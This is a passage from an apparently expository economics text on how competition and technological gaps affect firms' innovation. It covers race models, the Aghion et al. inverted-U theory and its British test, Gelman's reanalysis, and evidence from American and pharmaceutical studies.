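The replacement effect is tiny in the drastic case because the race lasts only four and a half months on average, so Alder gives up very little income from its old battery by finishing sooner. If the same research cost ten times as much, the race would last 3.6 years on average, and Alder would work 15 per cent less than Birch. An established firm's existing profits therefore reduce its research effort more in a slow race than in a fast one.

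Gilbert and Newbery argued that their disagreement with Reinganum came from the order in which firms moved in the two models, not from uncertainty. Vickers reviewed the dispute and concluded that no assumption about the order is entirely satisfactory if firms have to fix their research once and for all at the start. He also found that the incentive to keep out an entrant can fail if several established firms share the market, since each would rather let another pay for the patent. A joint venture between them may solve this.

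Patent law can also change who invests more. Parra models a series of innovations in which a follower may have to pay a licence fee equal to the profits its invention takes from the leader. The fee makes the follower bear the cost of replacing the leader's income. If the follower is likely enough to owe the fee, it invests less than the leader throughout the patent's life, which reverses Arrow's result. The leader increases its investment as its patent nears expiry, because it has less income left to replace.

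### Safe projects and gambles

Firms can also choose between safe and risky research. Suppose a firm in the tug-of-war can take on a free project that is equally likely to move it one stage forward or one stage back relative to its rival.

If Birch is one stage behind, its place is worth $90 million. The project gives it an even chance of a place worth $410 million or one worth $10 million, an average of $210 million. The gamble more than doubles the value of Birch's place because Birch has so little to lose. If Alder is two stages ahead, the same project would lower the value of its place from $1,680 million to about $1,520 million, so Alder turns it down.

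The usual rule that laggards gamble and leaders play safe is too simple even here. A leader that is only one stage ahead neither gains nor loses from the project on average. Level firms gain from it, because a level race costs them so much that breaking the tie leaves them better off on average.

A risky project can also keep a laggard from quitting. *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) studies a contest in which competitors can make risky moves. A follower that isn't too far behind stays in, hoping to catch up through such a move. As the moves become less risky, the model returns to ε-preemption, in which any lead is enough to drive the follower out. In the closest earlier model, by Anderson and Cabral (2007), the players' choices also affect how variable the state of the competition is.

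In *Two Ways to the Top*, firms can innovate conventionally or gamble on an unorthodox method, which the paper calls "crazy". Making the crazy method cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large but lowers it when the gap is small. With the cheaper method available, a follower loses less by falling far behind, so it has less reason to work hard to stay close. Getting far ahead is also worth less to the leader.

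## Why would level firms invest the most?

Level firms in a single-prize race work hard because the next success may decide who wins. A race without a finish has no such deciding moment, but level firms may still invest the most, because being level is unprofitable. Two battery makers with equally good cells have to undercut each other's prices, and a firm that pulls ahead can stop. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) built a model around this motive in *Competition and Innovation*.

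Economists proposed the escape-competition effect to reconcile theory with evidence. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) explain in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* that the growth theories of the time predicted that competition would discourage innovation, while studies of firms tended to find the opposite. The prediction followed the economist Joseph Schumpeter's 1943 argument that nobody will pay to develop an invention if rivals quickly compete away the profits.

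However, the replacement effect implies that a firm that earns less before an invention has more to gain from it. Fiercer competition can therefore encourage innovation if it lowers profit before the invention more than it lowers profit afterward.

### Two firms, at most one step apart

Suppose Alder and Birch sell identical batteries, and buyers spend $1 billion a year on them whatever the price. Each innovation halves the cost of making a battery. If Alder is one innovation ahead, it can charge a price equal to Birch's cost, and Birch can't sell anything at a profit. Alder's price is then twice its own cost, so half of its revenue is profit. The leader's profit, π₁, is therefore $0.5 billion a year, and the laggard earns nothing.

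If the firms are level, their profits depend on how fiercely they compete. In an all-out price war, both sell at cost and earn nothing. If they collude perfectly, they share what a leader would earn and make $250 million each. Aghion and colleagues measure competition by Δ, the share of the leader's profit π₁ that a level firm doesn't get. Δ is 0.5 under perfect collusion and 1 in a price war. A level firm earns (1 − Δ)π₁, so taking the lead raises its yearly profit by Δπ₁.

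Research works much as it did in the first battery example. A firm that advances at hazard rate n pays n²/2 a year. The laggard also benefits from knowledge spillovers. By copying the leader, it catches up at a rate of h a year even if it spends nothing, and its own research adds to that rate.

In this model, the leader can't get more than one step ahead. If Alder innovated again, Birch would automatically learn Alder's previous technology and still be only one step behind. Alder would gain nothing, so a leader does no research.

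### What each position is worth

A firm can be in one of three positions. Let n₀ be a level firm's effort and m a laggard's. Aghion and colleagues write one equation for the value of each position, using these terms:

| Position | Profit per year | Research cost per year | Rate of moving up | Rate of moving down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | π₁ | 0 | 0 | m + h |
| Level | (1 − Δ)π₁ | n₀²/2 | n₀ | n₀ |
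| Laggard | 0 | m²/2 | m + h | 0 |

In each equation, the value of a position times the discount rate equals its yearly profit minus its research cost, plus the expected gain from moving up, minus the expected loss from moving down. A level firm moves down when its rival, which is working equally hard, innovates first.

As in the earlier models, a firm raises its effort until the cost of the next unit equals the gain from a success. If effort n costs n²/2, the next unit costs n, so the firm's effort equals that gain. So n₀ is the value of leading minus the value of being level, and m is the value of being level minus the value of lagging.

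Aghion and colleagues solve the model for firms that don't discount the future, and their simulations gave the same results for firms that do. Firms that don't discount care only about their long-run average profit. Since every firm passes through all three positions repeatedly, its current position doesn't affect that average. The yearly returns from the three positions must therefore be equal, once they include the expected gains and losses from moving.

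A leader earns Δπ₁ more a year than a level firm. Both also risk losing value to a rival's research. The leader would lose n₀ if the laggard caught up, which happens at rate m. A level firm would lose m if its rival pulled ahead, which happens at rate n₀. Both expected losses are m × n₀ a year, so they cancel out when we compare the two positions.

Two terms remain. The laggard may catch up by free copying, which costs the leader hn₀ a year on average. A level firm gains n₀² a year on average from its own research and pays n₀²/2 for it, a net gain of n₀²/2. The two positions have the same yearly return when

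Δπ₁ = hn₀ + n₀²/2, which gives n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h.

A level firm's effort therefore rises with Δ, which is the escape-competition effect. Fiercer competition leaves the leader's profit at $500 million a year but lowers what level firms earn, so each has more to gain by getting ahead. The two threats cancel out, so the formula doesn't contain the laggard's effort, and a level firm's effort doesn't depend on how hard it expects a laggard to try to catch up.

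### Why the laggard slows down

The same comparison between being level and lagging gives

(1 − Δ)π₁ + n₀²/2 = (h + n₀)m + m²/2,

and therefore m = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀.

A laggard's effort falls as competition (Δ) rises, because competition reduces what the laggard can expect to earn by catching up. Aghion and colleagues call this the Schumpeterian effect.

Let h be 0.1 a year. The formulas give these results for the weakest and the fiercest competition:

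| | Weak competition (Δ = 0.5) | Fierce competition (Δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Level firm's profit before research | $250 million | $0 |
| Level firm's effort | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Level firm's research spending | $189 million | $410 million |
| Laggard's effort | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Laggard's research spending | $107 million | $60 million |
| Innovations per year with one firm ahead | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Innovations per year with the firms level | 1.23 | 1.81 |

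In a price war, each level firm loses $410 million a year because it sells at cost and still pays for research. It accepts the loss for a chance to lead for a while. Over the long run, each firm earns about $95 million a year after research costs, compared with $154 million under weak competition.

The laggard, Birch, reduces its effort mostly because Alder also works harder when the firms are level, so Birch is more likely to fall behind again soon after it catches up. The loss of a level firm's $250 million profit matters less. Without that profit, catching up is still the only way for Birch to reach the lead later, and the net gain from a level firm's own research rises by about $220 million a year, which nearly makes up for the loss.

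### When the laggard draws level

The table's two columns show that closing the gap has a much larger effect when competition is fierce. If Birch catches up under weak competition, the industry's rate of innovation rises from 0.56 to 1.23 a year, and combined research spending rises from $107 million to $377 million. Under fierce competition, the rate rises from 0.45 to 1.81, and spending from $60 million to $819 million.

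In this model, a level firm always invests more than a laggard, even under perfect collusion. But the jump is hard to interpret because the rates of 0.56 and 0.45 count only the laggard's catching up. No new technology appears while one firm leads, so the rate of advances at the frontier jumps from zero when the firms draw level.

The size of the jump also depends on h, how easy it is to copy the leader. If h were 0.6 instead of 0.1, innovation under weak competition would fall from 0.88 to 0.65 a year when the gap closed, because there would be nothing left to copy, even though combined research spending would rise from $40 million to $107 million.

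### The inverted U

Fiercer competition makes level firms work harder and laggards work less, so its overall effect depends on how much time firms spend in each position. Competition also changes how that time is divided. Griffith and Van Reenen call this the composition effect because, in an economy with many industries, it changes the share of industries in which firms are level.

In this model, an industry repeats a cycle: the firms are level until one pulls ahead, and that firm leads until the other catches up. Each cycle contains two innovations, so a shorter cycle means more innovation. Fiercer competition shortens the time the firms are level and lengthens the time one leads.

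In the example with h at 0.1, moving from the weakest to the fiercest competition shortens the average level spell from 9.8 months to 6.6 and lengthens the average spell with a leader from 21.3 months to 26.8. The share of time the firms are level therefore falls from 31 per cent to 20 per cent. The lengthening is larger than the shortening, so average innovation falls from 0.77 to 0.72 a year, although level firms work almost 50 per cent harder.

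With h at 0.3, average innovation first rises and then falls:

| Competition | Average level spell | Average spell with a leader | Share of time level | Innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.5 | 12.8 months | 17.8 months | 42 per cent | 0.785 |
| Δ = 0.72 | 10.0 months | 19.9 months | 33 per cent | 0.804 |
| Δ = 1 | 8.1 months | 22.3 months | 27 per cent | 0.790 |

A graph of innovation against competition would be shaped like an upside-down U. Aghion and colleagues attribute the rising part to the escape-competition effect, which operates when firms are level, as they are most of the time under weak competition. When competition is fierce, one firm is ahead most of the time, and the Schumpeterian effect on the laggard matters more.

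"Most of the time" is a loose description of the condition. According to their formulas, fiercer competition raises average innovation if the firms are level more than a third of the time and lowers it if they are level less often. With h at 0.1, the firms are level less than a third of the time even under the weakest competition, so average innovation only falls as competition increases.

Aghion and colleagues prove that, as competition increases, innovation may only rise, only fall, or follow an inverted U, depending on the parameters. With a leader's profit of 0.5, the inverted U appears only when h is between about 0.14 and 0.47. Competition only reduces average innovation when h is below that range and only increases it when h is above. The inverted U can also be very shallow. When h is 0.3, the highest rate is only about 2 per cent above the lowest.

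Differences in h also explain why industries could respond differently to the same increase in competition. A higher h, meaning easier copying, keeps firms closer together, so the escape-competition effect operates more of the time. Aghion and colleagues show that the inverted U then peaks higher and at a fiercer level of competition. They also predict that fiercer competition widens the average gap between firms, and they tested both predictions on British firms.

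Griffith and Van Reenen point to a 1976 model by Kamien and Schwartz that predicted an inverted U, although Aghion and colleagues wrote that they knew of no earlier model that did. In Kamien and Schwartz's model, firms compete for a patent and weigh the cost of faster research against the risk that a rival gets the patent first. The inverted U in this model doesn't depend on how often firms are level.

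The falling part of the curve also depends on the assumption that laggards can survive indefinitely without profit. Griffith and Van Reenen describe an extension by Beneito and colleagues (2017) in which fiercer competition may drive inefficient firms out of business. That threat gives laggards a reason to innovate, which offsets the Schumpeterian effect, so the overall effect of competition on innovation can be positive or follow an inverted U.

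### Longer leads

The 2005 model assumes that a leader does no research, so it can't show what happens as a lead grows. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2001) presents an earlier model in which leaders can keep innovating and extend their lead without limit.

The two firms' products are no longer identical, so a laggard still sells something. Competition here means how readily buyers switch between the products when prices differ. If price never makes them switch, a firm earns the same amount whatever its technology, so neither firm does research. If they switch very readily, a small cost advantage wins most of the market.

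The size of each innovation determines how a leader behaves. If innovations are very large, a single step gives the leader almost all the profit available, so it has hardly any reason to continue and the one-step limit is a good approximation. If innovations are very small, each extra step is worth about the same amount, so a leader invests about as much as a level firm.

A laggard may even work harder than the leader when innovations are small. In the model, one success closes the whole gap, so a laggard three steps behind gains about three times as much from a success as the leader does, and works about three times as hard. This does not happen if the two products are perfect substitutes, because catching up then brings no immediate profit.

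For innovations of intermediate size, Aghion, Harris and colleagues had to solve the model numerically. They chose parameters that roughly matched postwar American growth and research spending, with each innovation reducing costs by about 12 per cent. In the solution, level firms did more research than leaders. An extra step is worth most when firms are level or nearly level, and less to a firm that is far ahead, which already earns nearly all the available profit.

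Even if every firm worked equally hard, the frontier would advance twice as fast in a level industry, because both firms would be working on new technology. In an unequal industry only the leader is, since the laggard is trying to reach a level that already exists.

The assumption that one success closes any gap favors laggards. In a variant, Aghion, Harris and colleagues made catching up less likely the further behind a firm was. Leaders then did more research because a longer lead was safer, as in Piazza and Zheng's model. Level firms also did more research, laggards did less, and the firms were level less often.

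If a laggard can copy only the technology that the leader uses in its products, the leader sometimes does best to keep its latest innovation off the market. In the computed examples, no firm did this when its latest innovation put it only one step ahead.

### How much competition is too much?

Competition is better for growth in the model with unlimited gaps than in the 2005 model. Aghion, Harris and colleagues found that fiercer competition almost always raised growth. It could lower growth only when innovations were very large and copying wasn't too easy, and they considered innovations of that size far too large to fit the evidence on growth and research spending. The one-step limit, which made the 2005 model easy to solve, approximates very large innovations, so it may be partly responsible for the falling part of the inverted U.

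The negative effect is more common in the variant where distant laggards find it harder to catch up. In that variant, level firms respond even more strongly to competition, so they stay level for less time. Griffith and Van Reenen also report that Hashmi (2013) relaxed the one-step limit in the 2005 model. More competition could then raise innovation, lower it, or first raise and then lower it (an inverted U), depending on how close the firms' technologies were.

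Easier copying also has an inverted-U effect on growth. In most of the cases that Aghion, Harris and colleagues computed, a little copying raised growth by bringing firms level more often. A lot of copying reduced growth in every case, because no lead lasted long enough to be worth the research. In the 2005 formulas, with competition at its fiercest, raising the copying rate h from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers a level firm's effort from 0.90 to 0.74, but raises average innovation from 0.72 to 0.79 a year because firms are level more often.

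Later work uses these forces to explain slower growth. Akcigit and Ates (2019), in *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, separate a composition effect, which determines how concentrated markets are, from an incentive effect, which determines how firms respond to that concentration. They conclude that a slower spread of knowledge from leaders to laggards could be an important cause of declining business dynamism. The Economic Innovation Group's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) explains that gaps then widen, laggards are discouraged by their lower chance of catching up, and leaders relax because nobody is close behind.

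### More than two firms

The 2005 model and the model with unlimited gaps both have two competitors, which never leave the market. In *Are Markups Too High?*, Cavenaile, Celik and Tian (2023) allow up to four large firms in an industry, alongside many small ones. A small firm whose research succeeds becomes a large one and starts in last place, five steps behind the leader. A large firm that falls more than five steps behind drops out of the group of large firms.

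Cavenaile and colleagues estimated the model with American data from 1976 to 2004. In an industry with two large firms, a firm's effort peaks when it is one step behind its rival. Effort rises as the firm catches up from five steps behind to one, then falls steadily as it draws level and pulls ahead. Total innovation by the two firms is highest when they are level or one step apart. A large firm without any large rivals does no research.

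Cavenaile and colleagues note that with other parameter values, the model could produce the opposite pattern, with the least innovation in the middle. They chose their parameters partly to match an inverted-U relationship in the data between a firm's share of sales and its innovation, so the estimated pattern is consistent with that evidence but isn't an independent test of the theory.

Cavenaile and colleagues' results for competition differ sharply from those of Aghion, Harris and colleagues. In their estimated economy, most industries are already so competitive that more competition reduces innovation. They simulated the American economy after 1994 as if small firms had competed as strongly as in the previous two decades. Growth fell from 2.31 to 1.83 per cent a year, because lower profits discouraged both large firms and the small firms that hoped to become large.

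## Do closely matched industries innovate more?

Aghion and colleagues tested their model on British companies and found that industries patented most at a moderate level of competition, and that industries with closely matched firms patented more than others. The finding about moderate competition holds in a recent reanalysis only if all industries follow the same curve, and results from American data conflict. The finding about closely matched firms is more relevant to what happens when a laggard catches up, but the evidence for it is weaker.

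### The British test

The sample covers companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. Aghion and colleagues took every company whose name began with a letter from A to L and added all the large research spenders. Dropping companies with large mergers or missing data left 311 companies in 17 industries. They averaged the company data for each industry and year, which gave 354 observations.

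They measured innovation by counting each company's American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited more often. They measured competition by profit margins. For each company, they subtracted the cost of capital from operating profit and divided the result by sales. The competition index is one minus the industry's average margin, so 0.95 means an average margin of 5 per cent, and 1 means that prices only cover costs. They preferred margins to market shares because many British companies sold abroad, which made their share of the British market a poor measure of the competition they faced.

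Some industries patent more than others for reasons unrelated to competition. Aghion and colleagues therefore gave each industry and each year its own baseline. The estimate then depends on whether an industry patents more in the years when its margins are lower. With c for the competition index, their preferred estimate is

log of expected patents = 387.46c − 204.55c² + industry baseline + year baseline.

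This curve peaks where c = 387.46/(2 × 204.55) ≈ 0.947, which is a margin of 5.3 per cent. The median observation has an index of 0.95, so the data lie on both sides of the peak. The estimate implies these levels of patenting for an industry with a fixed baseline:

| Average profit margin | Patents, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|
| 13 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 5.3 per cent | 100 per cent |
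| 2 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 0 | 56 per cent |

The model can produce a curve of this shape, but the fall is too large. In the model's formulas for firms that don't discount the future, fiercer competition never lowers average innovation by as much as 11 per cent, whatever the leader's profit and however easy it is to copy. The fitted curve falls by 20 per cent between its peak and a margin of 2 per cent. Patents may not be proportional to innovation, but something other than the Schumpeterian effect on laggards probably contributes to the fall.

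Innovation can also affect competition. A company that invents something valuable may gain market power and raise its margin, which would make competition look worse for innovation than it is. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked for changes in competition that came from outside the industry. They used the Thatcher government's privatisations, the European single market programme, and rulings on industries such as brewing and razor blades by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the British competition authority. The single market programme removed trade barriers from 1988 and affected some industries more than others.

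They first predicted each industry's competition index from these policies and from conditions in the same industry in the United States and France. They then added the unpredicted part of the index to the main equation as a control. The curve hardly changed, and its peak moved only to 0.940.

This method works only if the policies affected innovation through competition alone. Correa (2011), in *Innovation & competition in a memory process*, reports that the policy instruments fail this requirement. One possible reason is that a privatisation may also change how a company is managed.

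The inverted U also appeared when Aghion and colleagues averaged the data over periods of about five years, which allows for a delay between competition and patents. When they replaced patents with research spending, the curve had the same shape but was no longer statistically significant. They had far fewer observations for that test because British companies did not have to report research spending before 1990.

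### What the test found about closely matched firms

Aghion and colleagues measured the gap between firms using total factor productivity, the part of a firm's output that its measured inputs don't explain. They calculated how far each firm was below the most productive firm in its industry, as a proportion, and averaged these gaps across the industry.

The data fit the model's prediction that fiercer competition widens the average gap. When an industry's average margin fell by five percentage points, its average gap rose by about 0.05. That increase is modest next to the sample's average gap of 0.49, and the estimate is imprecise. The direction is still informative because one might expect fierce competition to narrow the gap by driving out the least productive companies.

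As Griffith and Van Reenen explain, researchers rarely know the prices that individual companies charge, so a company with a high markup can look more productive than it is. The measured productivity gap may therefore partly reflect differences in market power, which the competition index is also meant to capture.

Aghion and colleagues also predicted that the inverted U would be steeper in closely matched industries, and reported that it was. They found that these industries, defined as those whose gap was below the median, patented more than the whole sample at any level of competition.

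The printed estimates support the difference in patenting better than the difference in steepness. When the two competition terms are allowed to differ for closely matched industries, the coefficients imply that these industries produce about 18 per cent more patents at the median level of competition. Their curve is less than 2 per cent steeper, and it peaks at a slightly lower level of competition, whereas the model predicts a higher one. The two adjustments are jointly significant, but neither is significant alone. The table lists no separate term for being closely matched, so the adjustments also pick up any general difference in patenting. Their joint significance therefore doesn't establish that competition has a stronger effect in closely matched industries.

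It is also unclear what the extra variable measures. The table labels it as the gap itself, which would reverse the interpretation. Hashmi (2011), who received the original data and computer code from Griffith, repeated the test in a working paper also called *Competition and Innovation*. He used an indicator for closely matched industries, which fits the signs in the original table and the surrounding text.

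In the model's worked example, innovation more than doubled when a laggard drew level under weak competition. The 18 per cent difference in the British comparison is much smaller, but the two figures measure different things. Even a closely matched industry contains companies at many distances from the frontier, so both sides of the British comparison mix level firms with laggards.

### Does the inverted U survive reanalysis?

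The study attracted new scrutiny in October 2025, when two of its authors won the Nobel prize in economics. In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2025) objected that the published data points seemed to flatten out at high levels of competition instead of falling. A quadratic curve can't flatten out and stay flat, so if the data rise quickly and then slowly, the best-fitting quadratic may turn down at the end even though the data never do. One reader of Gelman's post illustrated this by fitting a quadratic to the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100. The logarithms always increase, but the fitted curve peaks at about 82.

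Gelman then obtained the original data, which one of the study's authors had posted online. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he replaced the quadratic with two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. The second line could slope up, slope down or be flat. After he adjusted for industry and year, it sloped down in all 4,000 curves he drew from the range of plausible estimates. The published scatterplot had looked wrong partly because it didn't show the adjustment for industry.

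He also corrected the statistical method. The original study used Poisson regression, which is designed for counts and assumes that their variance equals their mean. The variance of weighted patents is much larger than their mean, so the method understates the uncertainty. In the model without industry baselines, the correction tripled the standard error of the quadratic term and left no clear evidence of a curve, but the evidence remained in the model with baselines.

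However, the result depends on the assumption that all 17 industries share one curve and differ only in their baselines. Gelman wrote that nobody would find the inverted U by fitting a separate curve to each industry, because the data are too sparse. Few observations have very high competition, and the downward slope there depends on patent counts in a couple of industries. Aghion and colleagues had examined the four most innovative industries and reported part or all of an inverted U in each. This is compatible with Gelman's claim, since part of an inverted U may be just a rising or falling line.

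Gelman also doubted that patents could track innovation within an industry over time. He was puzzled that furniture had so many patents and that electricity and gas services went from none to a great many. The industries may have been mislabeled. Gelman took their names from unofficial lists he found online, and the names include postal services and passenger transit, whereas Hashmi describes the British companies as manufacturers. Correct labels would not remove the general doubt about patents, since companies in different industries patent for different reasons.

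Gelman submitted a short version of the reanalysis, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, to the *Journal of Robustness Reports* in December 2025. The paper puts the probability that the common curve rises and then falls at over 99 per cent. That figure doesn't account for uncertainty about the choice of measures or about whether there is a common curve.

The relationship may also have changed during the sample period. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, used the same data and found a break in the early 1980s. Competition and innovation were positively related from 1973 to 1982 and unrelated from 1983 to 1994. Correa connects the break to the creation of a new American court for patent appeals in 1982. American law matters here because the data count British companies' American patents. If Correa is right, the inverted U may come from combining two periods with different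 relationships, neither of which was an inverted U.

### American industries

Hashmi's 2011 working paper repeated the British test on a much larger set of American manufacturers. These are the two datasets, as he describes them:

| | British data | American data |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | 311 | 7,789 |
| Industries | 17, broadly defined | 116, more narrowly defined |
| Observations | 354 | 2,756 |
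| Average competition index | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Average weighted patents | 6.66 | 5.53 |
| Average technology gap | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Hashmi found that more competition went with more innovation throughout the range. To explain the difference from Britain, he modified the model of Aghion and colleagues to allow longer leads. The modified model gives a rising line instead of an inverted U if firms are more closely matched in America than in Britain. Hashmi acknowledged that his data did not strongly support this condition, and the average gaps in the table are identical.

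Hashmi's journal article (2013), published under the same title, reports the opposite. It finds that American innovation falls mildly as competition rises. Hashmi attributes this to British firms being more closely matched than American ones, and again reports support for his explanation in the data. Both versions use margins and weighted patents for listed American manufacturers. One difference is that the working paper took its outside variation in competition from several measures of foreign competition, while the article took it from exchange rates weighted by each industry's trade.

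Either result could be correct, but together they make the model hard to test this way. It can fit a rising line, a falling line or an inverted U if researchers can choose which country has the more closely matched firms. A proper test would require an independent and precise measure of the gap between firms, but the available measure supported opposite rankings in two versions of the same project.

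If the British curve applied in America, an industry with a 24 per cent margin would be far to the left of the peak, where more competition should raise innovation. Only the working paper's results fit that prediction, not the article's. The comparison is rough, however, because the large difference in margins may partly come from the accounting data.

### What other studies have found

In a 2021 review of the debate, Griffith and Van Reenen list studies of South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France that support the inverted U, and studies of Sweden, Japan and the United States that cast doubt on it. Beneito and colleagues found that competition increased innovation in Spain. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, and that the relationship between competition and innovation is more often positive than negative. Griffith also co-wrote the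 original British study, but the second conclusion supports the escape-competition effect more than the inverted U.

There are several theoretical reasons for the variety. Schmutzler (2007), in *The relation between competition and innovation*, found that competition is less likely to raise investment when research spillovers are strong, and more likely to when investments build on each other. Under some conditions, it is also more likely to raise investment when initial competition is low.

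Correa (2011) found a similar result in data on 220 American industries. Competition increased innovation in industries where innovation depended on past innovation. Where innovation was memoryless, as in the earliest race models, more competition reduced innovation if competition was already high. The average effect across both kinds of industry would depend on how many of each were in the sample.

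Most of these studies compare whole industries, but Griffith and Van Reenen also describe earlier work they did with Richard Blundell that followed individual British companies. It used expert surveys that identified more than 4,000 important innovations since the Second World War. Industries that became more open to imports or less concentrated later produced more innovations. Within an industry, though, companies with larger market shares innovated more. An innovation also raised a company's stock market value by much more if its market share was already high.

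These two findings are compatible, because an industry may innovate more when competition is fierce while its leading firm may still have the most to gain from the next invention. The second finding fits Gilbert and Newbery's efficiency effect, in which an established firm innovates partly to keep a rival from doing so. But a firm with a large market share isn't necessarily the technological leader, so the finding isn't direct evidence of whether the technological leader works harder than the laggard.

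### When a new competitor arrives

A foreign company's entry can change competition at a known date, which makes its effects easier to identify than those of a gradual fall in margins. Aghion and other colleagues studied foreign entry in 2009 and, according to Griffith and Van Reenen, showed that its effect on domestic companies depended on the technological distance between the firms. The model predicts this kind of difference.

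Bloom and colleagues studied a similar shock, import competition from China, using data on half a million companies in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. According to Hashmi's working paper, they found that this competition increased research spending, patenting, the use of information technology and productivity. In a survey of more than 11,500 companies in 27 emerging markets, Gorodnichenko and colleagues also found that foreign competition stimulated innovation.

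This evidence favours the escape-competition effect, but it comes from Europe and emerging markets and may not hold elsewhere. Cheaper imports also differ from a rival's technical breakthrough. A foreign producer with older technology and lower costs can take a company's customers without getting closer to the frontier. The company then has a reason to move to products the foreign producer can't make, even though the technological gap between them hasn't closed.

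Changes in American competition policy have had mixed effects on innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Watzinger and colleagues (2020), who found that innovation increased substantially after the government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T. They also cite Kang (2020), who examined all the cartels that American authorities had prosecuted and found that innovation was higher while the cartels operated than after they were shut down. Kang attributes this to cartel members' higher earnings, which let them pay for research they would otherwise struggle to finance. This effect can't occur in the basic race models, because firms in those models can always pay for any research worth doing.

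### Products that last

A different approach is to model a single industry in detail. Hashmi contrasts his own broad comparison with studies like Goettler and Gordon's, which estimate how firms in one industry make decisions and then simulate how much they would innovate under a different market structure. These models can include features that are lost in an average across industries, such as how long the product lasts.

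Suppose 10 million households own a home battery that lasts ten years. About 1 million batteries wear out each year, and Alder, the only seller, earns $100 on each replacement, or $100 million a year. If Alder invents a cell so good that 3 million households replace their batteries early, it earns an extra $300 million at once but loses some later replacement sales.

Now suppose the batteries last only one year. Alder sells 10 million a year whether or not it improves them, so an invention raises its profit only if households will pay more or buy more. With the longer-lasting battery, Alder competes against the batteries it has already sold, which gives it a reason to keep innovating even without a rival.

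If Birch enters the market for the longer-lasting battery, Alder has a new reason to innovate, because it could lose its replacement sales. But Birch may also take some of the early replacements and force down the price of the rest, so Alder earns less from each improvement. Innovation may rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. The number of competitors and the average margin don't measure the pressure from a firm's own past sales.

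### From an industry to two rivals

An average across industries is most useful to someone who has to decide many cases. Griffith and Van Reenen cite Kai-Uwe Kuhn, a former chief economist at the European Commission's competition department, who argued that the most controversial mergers usually occur in markets with little competition. Those markets are probably on the rising part of the inverted U, where a loss of competition reduces innovation. A regulator who assumed that controversial mergers reduce innovation could be wrong about some of them and still be right on average.

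A forecast about Alder and Birch covers only one case, so there are no others to average over. In addition, almost all the industry studies estimate the effect of fiercer competition, not the effect of a narrowing gap between competitors.

Even the measure of how closely matched an industry is can mislead. Suppose two firms in an industry each have a productivity of 100 and the other eight each have 50. The average gap is 0.40, although the two leaders are exactly level. In a second industry, one firm has a productivity of 100 and the other nine each have 60. The average gap there is 0.36, so the British test would rank the second industry as more closely matched, even though no other firm is close to the leader.

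The baselines for each industry remove permanent differences between industries, but the average gap can still narrow because weak firms improve or disappear, without any change in competition between the leading firms. To find out how Alder responds when Birch catches up, a researcher has to know when that happened and compare what Alder did before and after.

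## How have firms responded when a rival moved ahead?

The few studies that track identified competitors find very different reactions. Drug companies hardly changed their research spending when their rivals did. Disk drive makers innovated more when they were behind the leader. Biologists who were likely to have a competitor finished sooner and produced less accurate results. Most of these biologists worked at universities rather than firms, but the study of them provides the best measurement of how much quality people give up to be first.

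### Rivals also respond to the same news

Suppose a university announces a promising new electrode material in March. A firm called Alder raises its research spending in April, and its rival Birch does the same in May. Birch seems to be responding to Alder, but both firms may be responding to the announcement. Rivals usually work on the same problems, so a new opportunity reaches all of them at about the same time, and their spending would rise together even if they ignored each other.

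A shared opportunity can also make a firm's reaction to a rival hard to detect. If Alder's lead discourages Birch from spending while the new material encourages it, the two effects may cancel out and leave Birch's spending unchanged.

A researcher can try to measure the opportunity and adjust for it, or find people who had the same opportunity but less reason to race. An experiment can go further and change only what people believe about their rivals.

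### Drug companies

*Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) used confidential records from ten large drug companies, five American and five European, that together did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records covered 20 years and were unusually detailed, showing spending on each research programme, such as the search for ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug. Cockburn later described the work in *Risk and Return* (1999), a book from the Office of Health Economics.

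Cockburn compares a drug race to the Klondike gold rush. When somebody finds gold, everyone should rush to the same place, so rival drug companies' spending should rise together. Each nugget found also leaves fewer for the rest, so a company should get less from its research when its rivals do well.

Cockburn and Henderson tested the first prediction by estimating whether a company spent more on a programme when its competitors spent more on theirs, adjusting for demand and scientific opportunity. Their most successful measure of opportunity was based on each year's 100 most cited life science papers, since such an important paper might prompt every company to start investing.

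A company's spending on a programme depended almost entirely on what it had spent the year before, and slightly on its sales of similar drugs. The 1994 article reports that rival companies' spending was only weakly correlated after adjustment for common shocks, while Cockburn later wrote that there was no correlation at all.

The second prediction also failed. Cockburn and Henderson measured productivity as important patents per research dollar, counting a patent as important if the company had filed it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. A company whose rivals were 10 per cent more productive than average was itself about 2 per cent more productive than average. They attribute this to spillovers between companies.

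The adjustment for opportunity matters more for the spillover result than for the weak connection between rivals' spending. If the list of cited papers missed some opportunities, rivals' spending should look more closely connected than it was, so the omission wouldn't explain the weak connection. But a missed opportunity could easily make all the companies in a field more productive at once, which would look like a spillover.

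The companies may have reacted to each other despite the weak correlation, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Suppose that in half the drug classes the companies are level, and each adds $1 million when its rival does. In the other half, one company is far behind and cuts $1 million when the leader adds the same amount. The average response is zero, even though companies in both halves react strongly. Cockburn similarly suggests that a company too far behind may give up, as in the models of preemption.

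A comparison of yearly spending may also have missed a slow response, because companies usually kept a programme's funding fairly smooth for three to five years. The study covers only drug discovery, and companies may behave differently when they develop and test drugs.

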